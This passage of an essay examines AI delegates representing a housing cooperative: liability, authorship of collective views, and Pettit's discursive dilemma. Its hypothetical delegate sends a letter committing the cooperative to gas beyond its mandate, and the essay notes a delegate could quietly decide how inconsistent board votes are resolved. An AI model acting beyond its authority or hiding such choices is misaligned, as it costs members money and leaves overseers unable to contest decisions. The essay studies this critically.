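Courts may also begin to consider how much of the result the user determined. One commentator, writing on the law blog internetcases, reads a ruling involving the AI company Perplexity, together with older cases, as a sign that it matters how specifically a person defined the objective, whether the system was general-purpose, and whether the result came from ordinary, foreseeable use. If this reading is right, a user who gives a general-purpose system a vague goal may be less closely connected to the result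 than one who specifies exactly what the system should do. It would be bad if groups could reduce their liability by giving vague instructions.

### Being bound without believing

Air Canada had to pay because of what its chatbot said, but the chatbot didn't change the airline's policy. Air Canada's policy before, during and after the conversation with Moffatt was to refuse applications made after travel, so the tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as false. If the statement had changed the policy, it would have been correct, and Moffatt would have been entitled to his refund under that policy.

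Legal attribution can differ from a group's attitudes because the two serve different purposes. The law has to decide who bears a loss, and it often chooses whoever could have prevented it or whoever an outsider reasonably trusted. Neither the ability to prevent a loss nor an outsider's trust shows what a group believes, accepts or prefers. UNCITRAL's guide limits attribution further, to identifying the person behind a system's output, and leaves liability for the consequences to other law. The guide also avoids saying that automated systems make "decisions," because that could suggest they have a will of their own.

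The cooperative could therefore pay the supplier 4,000 euros and still truthfully deny that it ever supported gas. By paying, it would admit only that the supplier had good reason to rely on the delegate. The cooperative could also support gas for years and owe nobody anything, because nobody had spent money relying on that support.

A ruling that the households actually authorized the delegate to choose a fuel can still be useful evidence of whether the cooperative supported gas, because both questions depend on much the same resolution and minutes. The ruling is less useful if the court finds only that the supplier reasonably believed the delegate was authorized, since that finding depends on the supplier's side of the correspondence.

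### Who answers for the 4,000 euros

If the mandate covered the choice of fuel, the cooperative gave the supplier an assurance and then changed its mind, so it should normally pay. The claim would be weaker if the supplier had acted rashly, for example if it could have waited a week for a signed order at no cost.

If the mandate didn't cover the choice of fuel, a human negotiator would have had to pay. Since the delegate can't, either the supplier or the cooperative has to bear the loss. The board had introduced the delegate as the cooperative's voice on heating, and a supplier could easily assume that this included fuel. The board could have corrected that assumption in one sentence. So the cooperative should probably pay here too, unless the supplier had read a resolution that excluded fuel.

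The supplier would also have a weak claim if it had only seen an email address, which is much worse evidence of authority than a letter from the board. DeMott describes a company that sold railcars for more than $115,000 to a man with an email address at another firm's domain. His check bounced, and a US court refused to make the other firm pay. The court reasoned that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president.

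If the cooperative pays, each of the 40 households bears 100 euros. The nine that voted against the delegate may object that the other 31 should pay about 129 euros each instead, since it seems unfair to charge the nine for a risk they warned against. But they would also have shared the savings from a good contract, and they joined a cooperative that decides by majority. If dissenters could opt out of the costs of any decision that went wrong, the cooperative could hardly make risky decisions. Garcia-Godinez similarly concludes that members of companies and states can share a duty to compensate because they are members, even if they were not personally at fault.

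Blame is different. On his account, the members who authorize an action take part in it intentionally and may have to answer for it, but they may have a good answer. The nine households that voted no can reply that they opposed the delegate and lost. The 31 have to explain why they thought the delegate was safe enough. They may have a good answer if they had read a fair description of its risks and set a sensible limit, but not if they had ignored a warning that it sometimes invented positions. A dissenting household that saw the letter on day 12 and kept quiet to prove its point would also deserve some blame.

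The five directors bear more responsibility than the other households because they instructed the delegate and could suspend it. The letter went out on day 12, so they had two days to correct it before the supplier paid for the reservation. It may be unreasonable to expect volunteers to read every message within two days, but in that case the board should have told the delegate to ask before taking a position on a new subject. The directors would deserve much more blame if the delegate had already made an unauthorized claim about solar panels and they had changed nothing.

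The vendor promised the supplier nothing about gas and had no say in whether the cooperative supported it. The vendor answers mainly to the cooperative, for how it described the product and whether it fixed known faults. If it advertised that the delegate never takes positions outside its written instructions, the cooperative may be able to recover the 4,000 euros from the vendor after paying the supplier. UNCITRAL's model law leaves such claims open. But the contract with the vendor may exclude or limit them, so the households should read it before they vote. If the vendor runs the delegate as a service instead of just selling the software, it may itself be a proxy in Garcia-Godinez's sense. He gives the example of an IT company that must compensate its client because an AI system it installed violates data protection rules.

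| | What they answer for | To whom | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cooperative as a whole | The assurance in the delegate's letter | The supplier | 4,000 euros, unless the supplier should have known better |
| The 31 households that voted yes | Choosing to use the delegate on these terms | The other households | 100 euros each |
| The nine that voted no | What they did or failed to do after the vote | The other households | 100 euros each |
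| The board | Its instructions and supervision | The households | Nothing extra, except perhaps for serious neglect |
| The vendor | Its claims about the delegate and any known faults | The cooperative | Up to 4,000 euros if it broke a promise or sold a faulty product |

All of them may have done what one could reasonably expect, and the delegate wrote the letter anyway. In that case, the cooperative still pays the supplier, but nobody is to blame for the letter. This is a real loss compared with a human negotiator, who could have explained her thinking and might have learned from the embarrassment, but it is fairly small in a dispute over 4,000 euros. It would matter more if the delegate had publicly accused a neighbor of stealing heat, since the neighbor would care more about an explanation and an apology than about money.

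The cooperative can reduce the problem by naming a director who agrees in advance to answer for the delegate. She would explain its statements to outsiders, apologize for mistakes and have them corrected. She shouldn't take the blame for mistakes she couldn't have prevented, and the role would be unfair if she had no control over the delegate. So she should be able to read all its messages, change its instructions and suspend it without waiting for the rest of the board.

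## Judging whether the view is still the members' own

Suppose two sisters can't agree on who should have their late mother's piano, so they let an uncle decide, and he gives it to the younger one. His decision binds them both because they agreed to accept it, but it would be odd to say that the older sister had decided to give up the piano. The households can end up in a similar position. Even if they authorized the delegate to choose a tariff, the choice fell within its mandate, and a director agreed to answer for it, a household could still say that the cooperative prefers a fixed price but that the household had nothing to do with that preference.

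This household lacks authorship, the relation that makes a collective view the members' own doing. Ludwig would reply that the household took part by helping to authorize the delegate. But members can help set up an arrangement without contributing anything to the views it produces.

Authorship matters more for some views than for others. Few households care who chose the payment dates, but many would care if the delegate announced that the cooperative supports a citywide ban on gas heating, even if the resolution clearly allowed it to. The philosopher Cristina Lafont writes in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* that being a democrat means accepting that everyone subject to the law has an equal right to co-author it. A cooperative isn't a state, and its members can move out, but they have a similar reason to want to help make the decisions they live under.

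### Four marks of authorship

One sign that a view is the members' own is that they supplied the reasons for it. Suppose many households told the delegate that they live on pensions and dread a large bill, and it chose the fixed price for that reason. The preference is then based on reasons the households gave. If the delegate would have chosen the fixed price whatever they had said, the preference isn't based on their reasons, even though the tariff is the same.

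Members may also have controlled the outcome, meaning that it would have been different if they had wanted something different. Skeptics about democratic self-government object that no individual has this kind of control. One household in 40, for example, has a say but can rarely change the result. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, answer that citizens can jointly author their political affairs by acting on intentions they share. Similarly, no singer in a choir controls how the piece sounds, but the performance still belongs to the singers. On this view, one should ask whether the households controlled the tariff together rather than individually.

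Endorsement afterwards is easier to get. The households read about the fixed price, think it over and accept it as their own position. This counts for something, but people often come to accept a decision because it is too late to change it. If they would have endorsed a variable price just as readily, their endorsement shows that they trust the delegate or don't much care, and it does little to make this particular choice their own.

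Finally, the members may have been able to contest the view. This requires that they knew about it in time and that someone with the power to change it had to consider their objections. Being able to contest a view seems too weak on its own to make them its authors. Tenants can contest a landlord's rules about bicycles in the hallway, but the rules are still the landlord's. Still, being able to object gives the households a way to take control if they start to care.

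The fixed price has these marks only to a small degree. Only the board gave a reason, when it told the delegate to keep costs predictable. The households can complain to the board, but nobody endorsed the choice before the supplier heard about it.

### Rousseau's objection to representatives

Jean-Jacques Rousseau would have thought even this too generous. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he says that a people's sovereignty lies in its general will, which citizens have as a body and which aims at their common good. He argues in the chapter *Deputies or Representatives* (Standard Ebooks edition) that nobody can represent this will, because someone's will is either the same as the people's or different from it. If a deputy's will is different, the people are obeying the deputy. Deputies are therefore only stewards who can't settle anything, and a law that the people haven't ratified in person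 isn't a law. Rousseau says that the English think they are free but are free only while they elect members of parliament. In an earlier chapter, he says that a people can hand over its power but not its will.

If Rousseau is right, the households can give the delegate the power to sign a contract, but they can't turn its preference for a fixed price into their will. His objection doesn't extend to executive matters, where laws only have to be applied and he thinks people can and should have representatives. If the general meeting resolves that predictable bills matter more than low ones, a delegate that picks the matching tariff is carrying out the households' will. But if it commits the cooperative to paying extra for uninterrupted heat, which no meeting has discussed, it is making policy for them. Many of the delegate's replies will fall between these two cases.

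Urbinati (2012), in *Rousseau on the Risks of Representing the Sovereign*, argues that Rousseau rejected representatives but not delegates. His delegates may debate a law and give their opinions, provided that the citizens make the final decision. She adds that he wanted the citizens to ratify proposals without debating them. The citizens therefore have control but don't have to give reasons. A cooperative could meet his standard by voting yes or no on texts its delegate had written, even if no household had contributed an idea to any of them.

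Human representatives dilute authorship too. Rousseau accepts this and concludes that very few nations have any laws. By his standard, the board's decisions aren't the households' own either, since the households don't ratify them. So anyone who thinks that an elected board can express the members' will needs a further reason to deny that a machine can. Urbinati defends representation as a proper part of democratic politics, not just a substitute for assembly in countries too large for one. But she thinks Rousseau teaches a healthy mistrust of indirect influence, especially the influence of people who shape opinions without any power to decide. A delegate that only drafts texts for a vote could have considerable influence of this kind.

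### What a machine adds

Urbinati also explains that Rousseau thought representation would make citizens unequal by dividing them into people who make and obey the laws and people who only obey them. A director of the cooperative belongs to the first group, because she pays the tariff she chooses. The AI delegate will never live under its decisions, and so lacks the households' stake in them, as does a professional negotiator who lives across town. That lack of a stake is a reason to let any outsider, human or AI, decide less than a neighbor could.

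A bigger difference is that one model can serve many groups at once. If 200 cooperatives in a city use delegates based on the same model and 190 of them come to prefer a fixed price, that might simply be the better tariff for most buildings. But if the same 190 switch to preferring a variable price soon after the developer releases a new version, and neither the households nor the market has changed, their preferences came more from the model than from the members. The agents on HABERMOLT tended to write similar opinions for different people, who rarely revised them. The board can check for this by giving several unrelated models the same information about the households and comparing the tariffs they choose.

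The members also miss the chance to change each other's minds. At a meeting, a household that wants the cheapest tariff might hear from a neighbor who couldn't pay last January's bill, decide that the fixed price is better, and vote for it. If the delegate weighs the two households' interests without them, it may also choose the fixed price, but the first household will still want the cheapest tariff. The Habermas Machine keeps some of the benefit of a meeting, because participants read, criticize and rank its drafts. Anthis and colleagues warn that a person represented by an AI isn't there to reconsider. One participant complained, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion," despite having given the agent an interview. But people whose agents spoke for them changed their budgets almost as much as people who spoke for themselves, so the loss may be smaller than one would expect.

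In some ways an AI delegate could give members more authorship than they have now. A board of five volunteers won't call 40 households before every letter, but the AI could send each household a short question on Monday and use the answers on Tuesday. The households would then supply more of the reasons than they do under most human boards.

### When majorities contradict each other

Pettit argues that the delegate can't, in general, avoid the problem by making no choices of its own and only reporting the board's majority view on each question. His reason is that a group needs positions that fit together, and majority voting can't guarantee that.

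Suppose the board has to decide whether to sign a contract. All five directors agree that the cooperative should sign if, and only if, the price is acceptable and the supplier is reliable. They vote on each question:

| | The price is acceptable | The supplier is reliable | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two directors | Yes | No | No |
| Two directors | No | Yes | No |
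| Votes in favor | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. The board holds that the price is acceptable, that the supplier is reliable, that these two things are enough for signing, and that the cooperative shouldn't sign. If the supplier asks what is wrong with the offer, the board has no answer, because it has officially approved everything that matters. The chess club avoided this problem only because it never took a separate vote on whether the library met all three conditions.

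The board has to give up something, and each option overrules a majority:

| Consistent position | Directors it overrules |
|---|---|
| Accept the price and the supplier, and sign | The four who voted against signing |
| Reject the price, and don't sign | The three who find the price acceptable |
| Reject the supplier, and don't sign | The three who think the supplier is reliable |
| Reject both, and don't sign | Both of these majorities |

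The three majority verdicts conflict, so any consistent position must depart from at least one of them, and at least three directors support each. The board could drop the rule that signing requires both conditions, but that would overrule all five directors. Overruling as few directors as possible would exclude signing but leave a tie between rejecting the price and rejecting the supplier.

Majority voting isn't the only culprit. Pettit reports mathematical results showing that roughly any procedure runs into such conflicts if it fixes the group's view on each question from the members' views on that question alone. The group also needs some way to look at its positions together. He describes a simple one:

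1. The members vote on a question.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with their earlier votes.
3. If it is, they adopt it, at least provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict.
5. They discuss these and reject one or more of them.

Pettit calls the result a constructed voice. A group that follows a dictator or a vote count adopts an existing voice, but here the members have to make one, and their votes don't determine it. The directors in the example can choose between several consistent positions. If nobody is willing to give way, they may have to dissolve as a group. Pettit adds that the members remain in charge throughout. That is plausible when they make the repair themselves, but the board could also leave it to someone or something else.

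### Who repairs the inconsistency

Suppose the board asks the delegate to turn the votes into a clear letter. The delegate notices the conflict and writes that the cooperative declines the offer because it doubts the supplier's reliability. The letter is consistent, and four of the five directors did vote against signing. But the delegate could equally well have objected to the price, and the supplier might have responded by lowering it. If told that it is unreliable, the supplier might stop negotiating.

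The directors' votes didn't favor either explanation, so whatever broke the tie came from the delegate. Worse, a fluent letter can hide the conflict. The two directors who doubted the supplier will think they persuaded a colleague, and the other three may not look closely at a letter that reaches the conclusion most of the board wanted. None of them can contest a choice they don't know about. Pettit allows a group to let a committee dictate the repair, but he has in mind a committee of members, who could at least explain their choice to the others.

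A rule fixed beforehand gives the members more control. For example, the general meeting could decide that the cooperative signs whenever majorities accept both conditions. The delegate would apply the rule without choosing anything, and every household could predict the result from the votes. In this case the cooperative would sign, although four of the five directors are against it. Those four might reasonably accept this, as people accept an unwelcome result in a fair election. But the members weren't thinking about this supplier when they adopted the rule.

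Directors can also exploit such a rule by misreporting what they think. If one of the two who accept only the price votes against it, the price fails by three votes to two and the cooperative doesn't sign, which is the result she wanted. The households could avoid this by having the board vote only on whether to sign. The board would vote no by four to one, but the cooperative would then have no official reason to give the supplier.

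The remaining option is to show the conflict to the board and let the directors resolve it. A director who doubted the supplier's reliability might learn that its last breakdown was seven years ago and change her mind. Four directors would then consider the supplier reliable and two would favor signing. The conflict would remain, but the directors would have learned that their real disagreement is about the price, and they could agree to ask for a lower one. Whatever they decide, some of them will have to give way, but they will do so themselves and for reasons they have heard.

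This takes an evening and may fail, so it would be too much for every small inconsistency in a year of letters. A fixed rule is probably good enough for payment dates. For decisions that matter, the members can make the choice themselves with the delegate's help. Pettit mentions a procedure in which a committee works out the consistent positions and the members choose among them. An AI delegate would be well suited to the committee's part. It could list the four positions, tell the directors how many of them each one overrules, and wait for them to choose.

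### Delegates for absent voters

Members can't control a decision if they aren't there, and some people hope AI delegates could vote for them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, review research on how people and AI systems affect each other's behavior. They cite a study of artificial delegates in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. According to the review, the delegates gave voters more equal influence and satisfied minorities more regularly.

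That study, *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025), is a computer simulation that involved no residents or budgets. The researchers mention participatory budgeting only as a setting where people miss votes. In each run, 20 simulated voters chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Fourteen voters belonged to a majority group and six to a minority with different tastes. The researchers averaged the results of 100 runs.

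Each option had five features, which could stand for such things as cost or feasibility, and each voter cared about them to different degrees. A voter approved an option if

$$w \cdot x + \varepsilon > \tau$$

where x lists the option's features, w the weight the voter gives to each, ε is random error and τ is the voter's threshold for approval. When a voter was absent, a delegate estimated w and τ from that voter's earlier approvals and voted accordingly.

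Shah and colleagues compared ordinary approval voting, where the most popular option wins, with three rules that compensate people who have often lost. Absences can distort these rules. For instance, one rule increases a voter's weight after each disappointing result and counts absent voters as disappointed every time, so they come back with too much influence. Under two of the three rules, absences made voters wait longer for a result they approved of and made influence less equal. When delegates voted for absent voters, both measures stayed close to their full-turnout levels until voters were missing more than half of the rounds. Beyond that, the delegates had too few votes to learn from.

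The simulation was a favorable test, because the voters followed nearly the same formula that the delegates used to predict them. The voters' preferences also never changed, and the voters never talked to each other. Han and colleagues somewhat overstate the results when they write that the outcomes matched those of full turnout, because Shah and colleagues also counted a match if the outcome was the same as it would have been with only the votes of those present.

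Real voters are harder to imitate. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) used ballots from US national elections and from a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau. They gave language models details about individual voters, including their age, political interests and views on types of projects, and asked the models to vote as those people would. On average, the AI and human ballots ranked pairs of options the same way 84.5% of the time in the US elections, which offered two options, but only 5.68% of the time in the actual Aarau vote and 28% in a hypothetical version of it.

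The winning projects matched much better than the individual ballots did, agreeing 69.9% of the time on average under two voting rules designed to represent voters proportionally. One of these rules divides the budget equally among the voters and spends each person's share only on projects that person supported. The researchers used models such as GPT-4o Mini and Llama 3 8B, which are old by now, and newer ones might predict individual ballots better. But with any model, errors in the ballots will often cancel out. A town could therefore fund mostly the projects its residents wanted on the basis of ballots that few of them would have cast. The residents would have reason to be pleased with a result they hadn't controlled.

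For a household that misses a meeting because of illness, a delegate trained on its past votes is probably better than no vote at all. Shah and colleagues are right that one shouldn't treat such an absence as consent. The case is weaker for a household that hasn't attended in five years. Its delegate would repeat reasons from its old votes, and perhaps nobody in the household still accepts those reasons.

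### How legitimate people find AI representation

Anthis and colleagues also asked participants how fair each process was, including whether it upheld ethical standards. Participants rated being represented by an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves, with no statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations). They rated both as fairer than the single AI system. So although participants were less satisfied when an agent spoke for them, they didn't clearly feel less fairly treated. The experiment didn't include a discussion with other people, but participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer that or agents. 80% were at least moderately worried that someone might manipulate such a system.

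A decision's legitimacy is better tested by asking the people who lost the vote than the people who won. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. An interactive display showed people's personal experiences with the policies, collected by an AI interviewer, next to the predicted support for each policy. Participants who used the display considered the decisions more legitimate, had more trust and felt they understood other people's perspectives better.

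This is encouraging for the nine households that voted against the delegate, who might accept the fixed price more easily if they could read why a neighbor needs predictable bills. However, the display changed how people felt about decisions but not how much they had influenced them. A board could use the same technique to make households content with choices they had no part in. Perceived legitimacy is therefore better evidence that members will go along with a decision than that the decision is their own.

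Other studies suggest that people notice the loss of control even when they like the results. In the survey experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), emphasizing the benefits of AI in routine government tasks increased trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about taking part in political discussions run by humans or by AI, and call the difference in responses an "AI penalty." In games described by Han and colleagues, players had to reach a common goal or risk losing money. Groups did better when the players acted through programmed agents, but most players said they would rather play themselves, possibly because the gains were very unequal.

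*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that an "AI mayor" candidate in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. Candidates lose support for many reasons, so the drop is weak evidence of what voters think about AI in general. The paper favors giving each citizen control of a personal agent instead of electing one system that listens to everybody. Each citizen would then at least have an agent they could correct.

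### Simulating members instead of asking them

A board in a hurry might skip the personal agents and have one system simulate all 40 households. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that governments shouldn't use simulated populations this way unless three conditions are met. Their workshop position paper reports no experiment, but the conditions are sensible for smaller groups too.

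Simulations of marginalized groups should not be treated as neutral technical results, because language models tend to stereotype such groups and the historical data used to check a simulation may itself reflect discrimination. Luo and colleagues also warn that a result that everyone first regards as provisional can gain authority once it enters the official record. If the minutes record that "pensioners would accept a cooler building at night," next year's board may rely on this without remembering that no pensioner said it.

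They also oppose simulating people without their participation. People should help choose the scenarios and decide what the simulation measures, not just comment on the finished results. If the simulation's predictions conflict with what people report about their own lives, developers should treat this as an error in the model. Members then become a source of reasons again, not just the subject of someone else's predictions.

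The third condition is accountability. The record should show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked it. The party that ordered it shouldn't control the check, and the people affected need a formal way to challenge how others use the results. In the cooperative, a board that wants to lower the heating at night shouldn't be the only judge of whether the simulated pensioners were realistic.

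These conditions would improve a simulation, but they wouldn't turn its output into the members' decision. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which draws on records of a South Korean public deliberation about two nuclear reactors, concludes that simulated participants shouldn't stand in for a public in policy decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political legitimacy rests on informed consent, so everyone has to be able to see how the members' opinions become a decision. This objection would apply even to a very accurate system. Hardly any household could check how a model arrived at a result of 31 to nine, although any of them could count raised hands.

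A simulation also adds little when there are only 40 households, because someone can knock on every door in a weekend. The board could still use one to find questions it hasn't thought of, such as how a colder stairwell would affect a neighbor with arthritis, and then ask the people concerned.
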